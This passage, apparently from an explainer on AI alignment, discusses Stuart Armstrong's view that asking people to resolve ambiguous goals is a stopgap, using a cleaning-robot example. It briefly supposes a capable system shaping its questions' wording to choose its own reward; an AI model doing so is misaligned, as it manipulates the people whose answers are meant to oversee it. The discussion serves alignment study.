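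Each answer also has to be a valid label for the new situation, and collecting it takes as much work as collecting any other label. A very capable system might predict how the wording of a question affects the answer, and could then in effect choose its own reward by choosing what to ask. Armstrong told AXRP that asking people is a "practical stopgap" for current systems. He thinks getting the right extrapolation among the candidates at all is a bigger challenge than choosing between them. With only its first two hypotheses, the cleaning robot might ask about the tools, but it would have no reason to ask whether it may disturb the builders, because both hypotheses give +2 for clearing the packaging.
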